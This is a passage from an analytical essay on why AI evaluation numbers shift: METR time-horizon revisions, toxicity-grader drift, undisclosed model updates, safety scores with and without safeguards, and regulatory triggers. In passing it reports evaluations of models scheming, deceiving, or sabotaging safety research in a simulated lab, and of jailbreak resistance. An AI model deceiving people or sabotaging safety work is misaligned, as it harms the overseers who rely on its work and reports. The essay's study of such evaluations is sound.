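| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% faster, based on a 20% fall in the doubling time. The number of doublings per year rose by 26%. Over a year, the time horizon grows 4.6-fold at the old rate and 6.9-fold at the new one.

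METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. It considers the new suite better and accepts that it measures something slightly different. That seems fair, but it means the shorter doubling time isn't evidence that progress sped up in the months between the two versions, since METR changed the tasks and measured many of the same models.

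The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days, but this is only limited reassurance. METR points out that the interval shows how far the estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two versions share many tasks. Replacing only some of the tasks should normally move the estimate less.

### How two GPT-4 scores changed the growth rate

A calculation with two models shows why the older scores matter so much. The doubling time between two models is the number of days between their releases, divided by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of their horizons. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came out 986 days after OpenAI's GPT-4 0314.

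| GPT-4 0314 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 min (old) | 289 min (old) | 5.74 | 172 days |
| 5.4 min (old) | 320 min (new) | 5.89 | 167 days |
| 3.5 min (new) | 289 min (old) | 6.37 | 155 days |
| 3.5 min (new) | 320 min (new) | 6.51 | 151 days |

The doubling time between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 falls from 172 to 151 days, and GPT-4's revision accounts for about four fifths of the added doublings. The growth rate depends on the ratio of the two horizons, and GPT-4's loss of less than two minutes was a larger proportional change than Opus 4.5's gain of 31 minutes. With GPT-5 as the later model, the two revisions would contribute about equally, because GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%.

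Revising GPT-4's time horizon had little effect on the trend since 2019, because GPT-4 came out near the middle of that period. GPT-4 is the first model in METR's trend line from 2023, and a revision at the start of a line changes its slope most.

METR had no version 1.1 results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so for the trend since 2019 it kept their old horizons and fitted a single line through the old and new scores. The agreement at 196 days is therefore partly a result of reusing those three scores. If re-measurement had halved GPT-2's horizon, a two-point calculation from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5 would give about 182 days instead of 196. But a change that large is unlikely because weak models' horizons depend mostly on the very short tasks, and all 73 added tasks came from the collection with the longer ones.

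GPT-4's new score of 3.5 minutes appears to come from GPT-4-32k-0314, a variant of the March 2023 model that can read longer texts. METR ran this variant on the new tasks shortly before it became unavailable. It used the old harness for that run and the new one for Opus 4.5, so the last row of the table compares models run in different harnesses.

### Separating the tasks from the harness

To find out how much the harness mattered, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both. The horizons are again in minutes:

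| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

Only GPT-4o and o3 had significantly different success rates in the two harnesses, and both did better in Vivaria. On the new tasks, the differences almost disappeared. GPT-4o's horizon was 6 minutes in Vivaria and 5 in Inspect, and o3's was 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect. METR concludes that the harness explains a relatively small share of the revisions.

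The change in tasks convincingly explains most of the rise in o3's time horizon. Changing the tasks in the old harness raised it from 94 to 116 minutes, and then changing the harness added only 3 more. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 5 minutes, and whichever change is made first accounts for most of the fall. The two effects interact, so there is no single correct way to divide the fall between them.

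A harness can alter a measured growth rate even if it affects only one old model. GPT-4o was released 560 days before Opus 4.5. On the old tasks, the time horizon's doubling time between the two models is 113 days in Vivaria and 102 in Inspect. If METR had been able to run the March 2023 GPT-4 in Inspect, and its horizon had fallen as GPT-4o's did, measured progress since 2023 would have looked even faster.

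### The correction of March 2026

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake. When its software fitted a curve to each model's results, it applied a penalty proportional to β². This technique, called regularisation, discourages extreme values, but here it made every curve flatter than the results justified.

Flattening a curve also moves the point where it crosses 50%. A strong model passes most of the tasks, because most are shorter than its horizon. To still predict those passes, a flatter curve has to cross 50% at a longer task length. A weak model fails most of the tasks, so its flatter curve has to cross 50% at a shorter length. The mistake therefore tended to raise the horizons of new models and lower those of old ones, and both errors make progress look faster.

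The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. The January figures predate it. If it cut Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20%, to 256 minutes, the doubling time from GPT-4 0314 would be about 159 days instead of 151. So the correction could reverse more than a third of the change that the new tasks caused in the two-point example.

Barry also tried other reasonable curves, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The standard curve can respond oddly to better results. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks of under 15 minutes, and when Barry changed all those failures to passes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the short failures, the fitted curve became much steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

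A model's time horizons at different success rates come from the same fitted curve. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, Kwa (2026) explains that this curve has only two parameters and can't fit the easy and hard tasks separately, so better results on hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon. Agreement between the 50% and 80% trends is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate measurements would be.

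### Leaving out the public tasks

About 15% of the version 1.1 tasks are public, and developers could have trained on them. Barry recalculated the horizons without those tasks. Most changed by only 5% to 10%, in either direction, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

The choice of tasks greatly changes the estimate of short-term growth. Opus 4.6 came out about two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of around five hours. Opus 4.6's horizon on the full set of tasks implies a doubling time of about two months. If its horizon is instead 7 hours 11 minutes, and Opus 4.5's is still roughly five hours, the doubling time is nearly five months.

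There is only weak evidence that the fall reflects an information advantage for Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. Nearly all of the difference came from the five tasks in METR's suite taken from RE-Bench, a collection of machine-learning optimisation problems. On four of the five, Opus 4.5 had passed between 0% and 50% of the time, and Opus 4.6 passed between 86% and 100%. Opus 4.6 also did well on other optimisation problems.

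All five RE-Bench problems in the suite are public, so removing the public tasks removes them too. The comparison therefore can't distinguish a model that has seen the answers from one that is good at this kind of problem. METR would need private tasks of the same kind to tell the two apart. Barry thinks the scores are legitimate and that the result shows how much a few tasks can change a time horizon.

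### Longer tasks in November 2026

By spring 2026 the best models could do most of the suite. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends are 3.6 doublings apart, or about 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the width to the small number of long tasks that the model still fails. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

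METR's chart has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title also includes the words "are getting harder to measure".

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage, METR's update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse where the work called for judgment. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed were useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

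With longer tasks, the best models can again fail often enough for METR to locate their 50% point. But longer tasks also create a new way the measured growth rate could be wrong. METR can connect old and new tasks only through models that have attempted both, and the early GPT-4 snapshots are no longer available. If METR relies on estimates of how long people would take, an error in those estimates affects the newest models most.

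Suppose the best horizon really grows fourfold in eight months, doubling every four months. If the tasks that determine the later horizon take people half as long as METR estimates, METR will measure eightfold growth and a doubling time of 2.7 months. Such an error is plausible, since Barry found that one estimate in five differs from the true length by a factor of more than about four.

The tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely to have times that are too high, just as the top entry among many equally good models is likely to be a lucky one, so errors at the top of the scale don't simply cancel. Using a rough statistical correction, Barry estimates that this bias could justify cutting the best models' horizons by about 30%, but can't rule out anything from no cut to 60%. Capping every task at eight hours lowered recent horizons by only 10% to 15%.

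### Why the doubling time moves less than the horizons

A 30% error in a time horizon is only about half a doubling. If Opus 4.5's horizon were 30% lower, it would be 224 minutes, or 64 times GPT-4's 3.5 minutes. That is six doublings in 986 days, so the doubling time would be 164 days instead of 151, a difference of only 9%. If the same percentage error affected both models, the doubling time wouldn't change.

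A re-analysis of the human times shows the same pattern. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) objects that METR treats human times as exact and ignores people who tried a task and failed. Including failed attempts makes tasks look longer and raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between people could multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

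This is good evidence that the exponential trend doesn't depend on how METR averages its human times, but not that the trend is equally insensitive to the choice of tasks. The January update changed the tasks, and the doubling time since 2023 fell by 21%. Barry likewise considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than the statistical method.

ErnestScribbler couldn't test one other possible bias. If METR gave harder tasks to more capable people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and recent models' horizons would be too low. In the two-point example, if those people worked twice as fast as the people who did the easier tasks, Opus 4.5's corrected horizon would be 640 minutes, and the doubling time would fall from 151 to 131 days. METR would have to release data on who did which tasks before anyone could check.

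### Whether every doubling is equally hard

Nguyen and Fithian question an assumption behind METR's curve, that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for a model by the same amount. They tested this with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Their statistical model estimates an ability for each system and a difficulty for each task, and uses a flexible curve to relate difficulty to human time.

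Difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length over most of the range but barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted results on withheld groups of tasks better than METR's type of curve on all twelve measures, mainly because it described models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes more accurately. Some of those models' horizons moved outside METR's 95% intervals.

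Their model also accounts for correlation between repeated attempts at the same task. If attempts were independent, a system should pass every time or fail every time on about 60% of tasks. The actual figure was 83%, so repeating a task adds less information than METR assumes in its calculation.

The flat stretch may explain why the two GPT-4 horizons changed so much in January. When success hardly depends on task length, a small change in the results can move the 50% point a long way. The flat stretch also affects how to read the two-point example. GPT-4 0314 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and 3.1 of the 6.5 doublings from there to Opus 4.5 are below 30 minutes, where longer tasks are barely harder.

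Nguyen and Fithian explicitly don't challenge the exponential growth. Their own estimates of ability, once rescaled, almost match METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's numbers may therefore be a good measure of ability on these tasks even where they are poor measures of task length in minutes. This supports the shape of the chart more than it supports statements such as "this model can do tasks that take three times as long".

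The same doubt applies to tasks longer than a day. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising with human time as it has so far. If difficulty again stays nearly flat over some range of the new, longer tasks, measured horizons will shoot up without a matching gain in ability, while a steep rise in difficulty will make progress seem to stall.

The past trend also gives little indication of which curve to extend into the future. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four statistical models to the version 1.1 data. All four fit about equally well and give similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differ greatly. A robust doubling time can therefore describe 2023 to 2026 accurately without reliably predicting 2028.

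### Evidence from other tests and from work inside companies

METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though the lengths of the time horizons differ widely. A critic of the chart, commenting at Transformer, replies that the benchmarks behind those trends share METR's weaknesses, since many use guessed human times and unrealistic tasks, and AI companies train hard for all of them. If the benchmarks have the same biases, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent benchmarks would be.

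Epoch AI found some support for a narrower reading. Three of its measures showed that progress had accelerated, but they concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and developers can easily train models on the results. A fourth, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It tests models without outside tools, a setup that recent training has not focused on. Epoch AI warns that it could have missed a change because it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

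AI companies' records of their own work pose a stronger challenge. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons from OpenAI's and Google's internal use with METR-style horizons for the same models. The METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. However, they were extrapolated from an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks, so part of the gap may come from converting index scores into horizons.

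METR's definitions could explain another large part of the gap. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear rules for success, while research inside a company depends on context and often has no such rules. METR also times people who are new to a project. Someone who already knew the code would finish sooner, so the same task would count as shorter. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. The gap is a good reason not to read a 12-hour horizon as 12 hours of a researcher's job, but it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

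Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. A fixed difference between the two kinds of work can't explain this, because it would cancel out in a growth rate. But the period is only four months, and a company's staff don't give their models a fixed set of tasks. If they hand over messier two-hour jobs as the models improve, the success rate on two-hour jobs can stay flat.

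## Safety scores that refer to different versions

METR uses programs to check whether a model has completed a task, but many safety tests use another model to judge whether a text is harmful. The judge's developer can retrain it between two tests. Filters and system prompts also affect safety scores more than most capability scores, because companies often add them to prevent harmful answers.

### A toxicity grader that became more lenient

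Google's Perspective API rates the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1, and researchers usually count a score above 0.5 as toxic. RealToxicityPrompts is a collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web, with 25,000 from each quarter of this scale as Perspective scored them in 2020. A tester gives a model the opening of one of these sentences and scores the continuation.

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the same sentences with Perspective in February 2023. Only 5,228 remained in the top quarter of the score range, and the number in the bottom quarter had grown to 48,600. The number of openings rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Because the texts were identical, these changes came entirely from Perspective.

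In April 2023, researchers re-scored the stored outputs of models on HELM, a Stanford University benchmark that adds models as they come out. The share of continuations that counted as toxic changed for 13 of the 37 models, which caused 24 changes in rank. The table shows four of the models, where rank 1 is the least toxic.

| Model | Toxic share, published | Toxic share, re-scored | Old rank | New rank |
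|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-curie-001 | 10.7% | 9.0% | 35 | 23 |
| OpenAI text-babbage-001 | 10.4% | 9.5% | 32 | 27 |
| OpenAI text-davinci-002 | 10.1% | 10.1% | 31 | 34 |
| Anthropic stanford-online-all-v4-s3 | 9.3% | 9.5% | 26 | 31 |

Text-curie-001 rose 12 places because of a net change of about 85 verdicts on its 5,000 continuations. Text-davinci-002 fell three places although its score stayed the same. The newest models' scores didn't change, so HELM had judged some older models by a stricter standard. HELM was only about six months old at the time. Pozzobon and colleagues worked at Cohere, whose models were among the least toxic both before and after the re-scoring.

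Papers on making models less toxic often copy older methods' scores from earlier papers. UDDIA, one such method, had a published score of 33.2% on a measure of worst-case toxicity. Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored the same text a few months later and got 23.6%. A new method no better than UDDIA would have seemed 9.6 points better if its inventors had scored their own text with the current version of Perspective but copied UDDIA's published score.

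Re-scoring only the continuations creates a different error. The test reports results separately for toxic and non-toxic openings, and about 10,000 openings in the toxic group now count as non-toxic. If a researcher keeps the old groups, these milder openings make models look less toxic than they would if the openings were re-scored too.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers keep a control set of texts and re-score it whenever they add a model. If the control scores change, the maintainers should re-score all the older models. Re-scoring needs only the models' stored outputs, so it works even for models that providers have retired.

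Freezing the grader would also keep scores comparable, but language changes. For example, "gammon" has gone from a word for ham to a political insult in Britain. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models and moderation tools on posts from 2017 to 2022. Perspective's F1 score for detecting hateful posts varied between 0.35 and 0.51 depending on the year. F1 penalises both misses and false alarms, and the best possible score is 1. Models' rankings on four undated tests didn't reliably predict their rankings on dated posts or on sentences with new words. The paper calls this a clear misalignment, but the 90% interval for every correlation includes zero, so a weak positive relationship remains possible.

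### Safety results without an exact version

Stored outputs help only if readers know which model produced them. Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard, from August 2026, rates nine providers on 29 questions about how they disclose versions, changes and safety tests. These are some of the results:

| What the provider does | Providers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
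| Compares the safety of successive versions | 6 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its changelog | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 |
| Ties its content policy to a model version | 0 |
| Lets an outsider match the served model to its evaluation | 0 |

Seven of the providers also run a chatbot, and none of them discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses. A regulator who finds a problem in one of these chatbots therefore can't tell whether the version sold to other companies has the same problem.

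One person scored all the providers. The co-author then audited the evidence but didn't score independently, so nobody knows how closely two raters would agree. OpenAI got 23 of 37 points and Meta got 8, but gaps of only a point or two mean little. The zeros are more reliable because Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples to each one.

The last zero in the table partly reflects a very demanding criterion. When an API returns a dated model name, that name is only the provider's claim about which model it served, and outsiders have no copy of a closed model to check it against. The scorecard measures what providers let others verify, and gives no evidence that any of them tested one model and secretly served another.

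Even extensive documentation can leave it unclear which version of a model was tested. OpenAI's forty-page system card for GPT-5, a report on the model's tests and risks, gives safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". OpenAI's API offers a dated snapshot, gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card doesn't specify which snapshot produced the scores. If an auditor finds that the dated snapshot gives harmful answers more often than the card reports, they can't tell whether the model changed or the card described a different one. OpenAI's usage policies apply to the whole service, so they don't show which rules were in force during the tests.

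Anthropic is the only provider that names the snapshot it evaluated, and Abraham and Bucknall count it only as a partial exception. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, and the model's API name refers to one fixed snapshot. But some results for dangerous capabilities are the highest score from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards.

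Reporting the highest score is sensible for judging the worst case, but it can mislead in a comparison. With four equally capable snapshots and a random error of about 2 points in each score, choosing the highest adds about 2 points on average, so the model will tend to look more dangerous than an identical rival tested once. Including a version without safeguards may raise the highest score much more.

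Buying a model from a company other than its developer adds uncertainty. Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have, so the same GPT-5 model can refuse different requests on the two services. Of the seven hosts in the study, only Together AI discloses the numerical precision of each model. Hosts also keep models for different lengths of time. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, while Amazon listed its version until September 10.

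Replicate, another host, identifies each deployment by a *content hash*, a code computed from the files, and keeps old versions available. An evaluator can record the hash and later request the same files. The evaluator still relies on Replicate to run those files, but the hash is a much more precise reference than a family name.

Contracts can discourage outsiders from running their own checks. Abraham and Bucknall count six of nine providers as restricting benchmarking, but only Cohere's terms mention it explicitly. The other five forbid certain competitive uses, and those terms could plausibly cover benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest.

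### The same model with and without safeguards

Even an exact snapshot can have several safety scores. Anthropic's Transparency Hub reports how often two of its models acknowledged other points of view, both through the API and on the claude.ai website:

| | API | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45.7% | 52.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41.4% | 60.2% |

Sonnet 5.5 did worse than Sonnet 5 through the API but better on the website, where a system prompt tells Claude to engage even-handedly with different views. Comparing Sonnet 5 on the website with Sonnet 5.5 through the API would mix the effect of changing the model with the effect of changing the setting, and would show a fall of 11.5 points. Comparing Sonnet 5 through the API with Sonnet 5.5 on the website would have the same problem and show a rise of 14.5 points.

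Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions on claude.ai than through the API without a system prompt. Safeguards can also hide a difference in capability. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8, that model was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most cybersecurity tests without safeguards, but with safeguards, the two models were comparable.

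The score without safeguards is better for estimating what an attacker could do after getting around the filters, while the score with safeguards is closer to what an ordinary user will encounter. Comparing one company's model without safeguards to another's service with them would mostly measure the effect of the safeguards.

### Whether a score carries over to the next release

A company that chose a model for its good safety scores may assume that the next release is about as safe. In *The Moving Target* (July 2026), Fan, Li and colleagues checked this assumption with twelve open models: three successive releases each from the Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma lines. They asked 200 questions from each of five tests covering truthfulness, social bias, toxic language and refusals, using three different prompts for each question.

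Scores changed by an average of 8.0 points from one release to the next, counting rises and falls alike. In simulations where the models' true accuracy stayed the same, the average change was 2.2 points. Later releases were often worse, with 19 of the 40 changes going down. The lines also differed greatly, as the published scores show:

| Model line | Average change, in points | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
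| Mistral | 3.7 | Up 6.5, on two tests |
| Gemma | 8.3 | Up 34.7, social bias |
| Yi | 8.6 | Up 15.5, social bias |
| Qwen | 11.3 | Down 26.6, truthfulness |

Reusing an old release's score for a new one would have worked tolerably for Mistral but badly for Qwen, whose third release scored lower than its second on all five tests. A buyer couldn't have known this without testing both releases. Changes in model size don't explain the result, since scores still changed by an average of 7.7 points when the size stayed the same.

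The audit has serious limits, most of which Fan and colleagues state. Four of the five tests were modified, and two of those used labels that only approximate what the original tests measure. The models had at most 12 billion parameters and ran at low numerical precision. The simulation treats scores as independent even though the models answered the same questions, so the ratio of 8.0 to 2.2 is a rough guide rather than a formal significance test.

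Some score changes may also come from the answer format. Each model could write at most 64 tokens, even when the prompt asked it to reason first, and the grader then looked for the last option letter. A wordier release could lose marks because it ran out of space. Its score would really change, but that wouldn't show that the model had become less truthful. The study is good evidence against reusing a score without a new test, but it can't show how much scores change for larger or closed models.

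A model's average score can also stay the same while its behaviour changes. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared model versions question by question. Among the questions that suited the analysis, Llama improved on 34% and got worse on 28%. These weren't safety questions, but the same pattern could matter a great deal in a safety test. If a new version refuses ten more requests for insults and ten fewer for poison recipes, its refusal rate stays the same but the risk rises.

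Developers sometimes run a smaller set of tests on a modest update, as Anthropic did when it checked Claude Opus 4.1 for meaningful differences from Opus 4. This is much better than copying the old scores, but it can find changes only in the areas tested. A model with a similar overall profile to its predecessor can still improve in some areas and get worse in others. In its announcement of Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported that the model was more honest than Opus 4.6 and better at resisting prompt injection (hidden instructions in material the model reads), but modestly worse at avoiding overly detailed harm-reduction advice about controlled drugs.

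### Comparing laboratories

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) compares Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI accessed the Claude models through a public API, usually with reasoning switched on. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI warned that the results were not an exact like-for-like comparison.

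One test used conversations in which people had tried to make particular versions of OpenAI's models break their system prompts' rules. OpenAI replayed the same messages to Claude. This favours Claude, because nobody had searched for its weak points in the same way. Claude did slightly better than o3, but this is only weak evidence that Claude was harder to attack.

Another test disguised 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways each. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI checked many replies by hand and attributed most of the difference to grader errors. The grader often counted a polite redirection as a failure, and Claude gave more such replies. OpenAI found that, despite these errors, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly easier to trick.

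Reasoning settings also affected the results. Opus 4 did worse with reasoning than without it on tests of scheming, in which a model might deceive people to pursue a goal. The two companies' tests also ranked the models differently. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 behaved best, while o4-mini was among the models more willing to help with misuse. Yet o4-mini had been one of the strongest in OpenAI's jailbreak test, which measured how well models resist disguised requests, a different skill from refusing open ones.

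GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were already available when the companies published their results on August 27. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to jailbreak than o3 in these tests. But the tests don't establish which company's models were safer overall, and they give little information about products with all their safeguards in place.

Outside testers often get a model before its release, when their findings can still influence the developer. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside a simulated AI laboratory. The UK's AI Security Institute compared GPT-5 with three Claude models: Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an early pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5.

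The results for the early snapshot apply to the released Opus 4.5 only if Anthropic made no relevant changes before release. The testers could read the Claude models' full reasoning but not GPT-5's, so they were more likely to notice when a Claude model considered sabotage and decided against it. Comparing the models' actions is therefore more reliable than comparing their apparent reasoning.

Another problem arises when a system card compares a new model with a rival's older one. In a hypothetical example, a company's new model answers 2% of a set of harmful requests, and a rival's model from the previous year answers 6%. The company can claim an improvement over that older model, but the rival's current model may answer only 1%. The new model may also have the advantage of training on jailbreaks that became public after the older model's release. Testing both companies' current models with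 new attacks would remove much of that advantage.

Tables from independent organisations can mix old and new models too. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) gives scores that the institute retrieved on November 3, 2025, where 1 is best:

| Model | Average of five tests | HarmBench | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
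| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Grok 4 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.95 |

DeepSeek R1 dates from January 2025, seven months before GPT-5, and DeepSeek had released V3.2-Exp by the time of the table. In the table, R1 did much worse than GPT-5 on HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, but this doesn't show how safe DeepSeek's latest model was in November. Nearly all of R1's deficit comes from HarmBench, so the overall average makes the difference seem broader than it was.

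The institute's earlier table can't fill the gap. *Indicator TrustLLM Benchmark* (Future of Life Institute, July 2025) used a different test and gave OpenAI's o3 a score of 0.61. Most of the difference between that score and GPT-5's 0.98 four months later seems to come from the change of test rather than from improvement by OpenAI, since the July scores for all seven companies' models lay between 0.60 and 0.64.

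### When a change requires a new evaluation or report

European and Californian rules both tie some duties to changes in a model. The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers models that could pose systemic risks. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that sign the code must go through the full risk-management process before releasing such a model in the EU and before any significant update. ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that a company must submit a Model Report before release and update it as risks change.

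The California law SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million (National Law Review). The law sets reporting duties for changed models and safety frameworks (statute text, Counsel Stack) and for incidents and internal use (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

| What happens | Duty under SB 53 |
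|---|---|
| A developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model | Publish a transparency report before or at deployment |
| A large developer materially modifies its safety framework | Publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days |
| A critical safety incident occurs | Report it to the state within 15 days |
| A large developer assesses catastrophic risks from internal use | Send the state a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |

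The first duty concerns the model, while the second concerns the company's written plan for managing risk. A large developer that fails to publish a required document faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*.

It is hard to decide how large a change must be to count. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, notes that SB 53 doesn't define a "material modification" of a framework. Abraham and Bucknall find the same vagueness in terms such as "substantial modification" across AI rules generally. The European Commission has published an indicative threshold based on training compute, but it mainly concerns fine-tuning. A new system prompt uses no training compute, yet the Sonnet scores suggest it can change an answer rate by almost 19 points.

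Abraham and Bucknall propose three clearer triggers. A large enough change in capability or refusals, or a new dangerous ability, would require a full re-evaluation. A smaller but measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation. Any change to a component such as the system prompt, safety classifier or routing would require a logged disclosure, even if no one had measured an effect. The last trigger is the easiest to apply because a company knows when it edits a component. It would cover changes like the ones that made Claude Code worse in 2026.

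The numerical triggers would need large tests. Suppose a rule required a new evaluation after a 5-point change, and a company measured each version with a separate random sample of 200 questions. For scores near 50%, chance alone would trigger a new evaluation about a third of the time. With 2,000 questions per version, that would happen about once in 600 comparisons. Asking both versions the same questions would usually reduce false alarms further.

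Companies could also keep their scores stable on a known set of questions while their models' behaviour changed elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the questions to make this harder. Each rotation would change the test, so the company would have to run the previous version of the model on the new questions before anyone could tell whether the model had changed.

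## Risk measured against what is already available

Many risk assessments compare a model with what people can already do without it, rather than with its predecessor. That baseline rises as AI spreads, even if nobody changes the model or the test.

An *uplift trial* measures how much a model helps people. Researchers give one group a task and a model, and give a control group the same task with only the internet. Suppose 60% of the people with the model succeed, compared with 20% of the control group, a ratio of 3. Search engines then start putting AI answers above their results, and the researchers repeat the trial with the same model.

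| | With the model | Internet only | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 60% | 20% | 3.0 | 40 points |
| Repeat | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 20 points |

The first ratio measures what the model adds for someone without AI, and the second measures what it adds for someone whose search engine already includes AI. The model's users are as capable as before, but everyone else has become more capable, so if the task is dangerous, the total danger has gone up. Someone who saw only the ratios might mistakenly think the model had become safer.

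A high baseline also limits how large the ratio can be. Success rates can't exceed 100%, so if the controls succeed 40% of the time, the ratio can't exceed 2.5, even with a perfect model.

### Two biology trials that kept AI from the controls

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks of summer 2025 working on five laboratory tasks without human guidance. The 76 controls could use search engines and YouTube and read forums, but firewalls blocked every known language-model tool, including the AI overviews in search results.

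The other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. They had GPT-5 for only the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last five, so the results don't reflect a single set of models.

The main measure was completion of three core tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five controls (6.6%) completed them, and the difference was not significant. On cell culture, one of the three tasks, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of controls (p = 0.059). The ratio of these success rates is about 1.25. It would have been 1.8 if everyone with models had succeeded.

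The trial was too small for such low completion rates. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of controls and 40.4% of participants with model access to finish the core tasks. Their post hoc analysis of all five tasks pooled together estimates that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but it can't distinguish a modest benefit from none.

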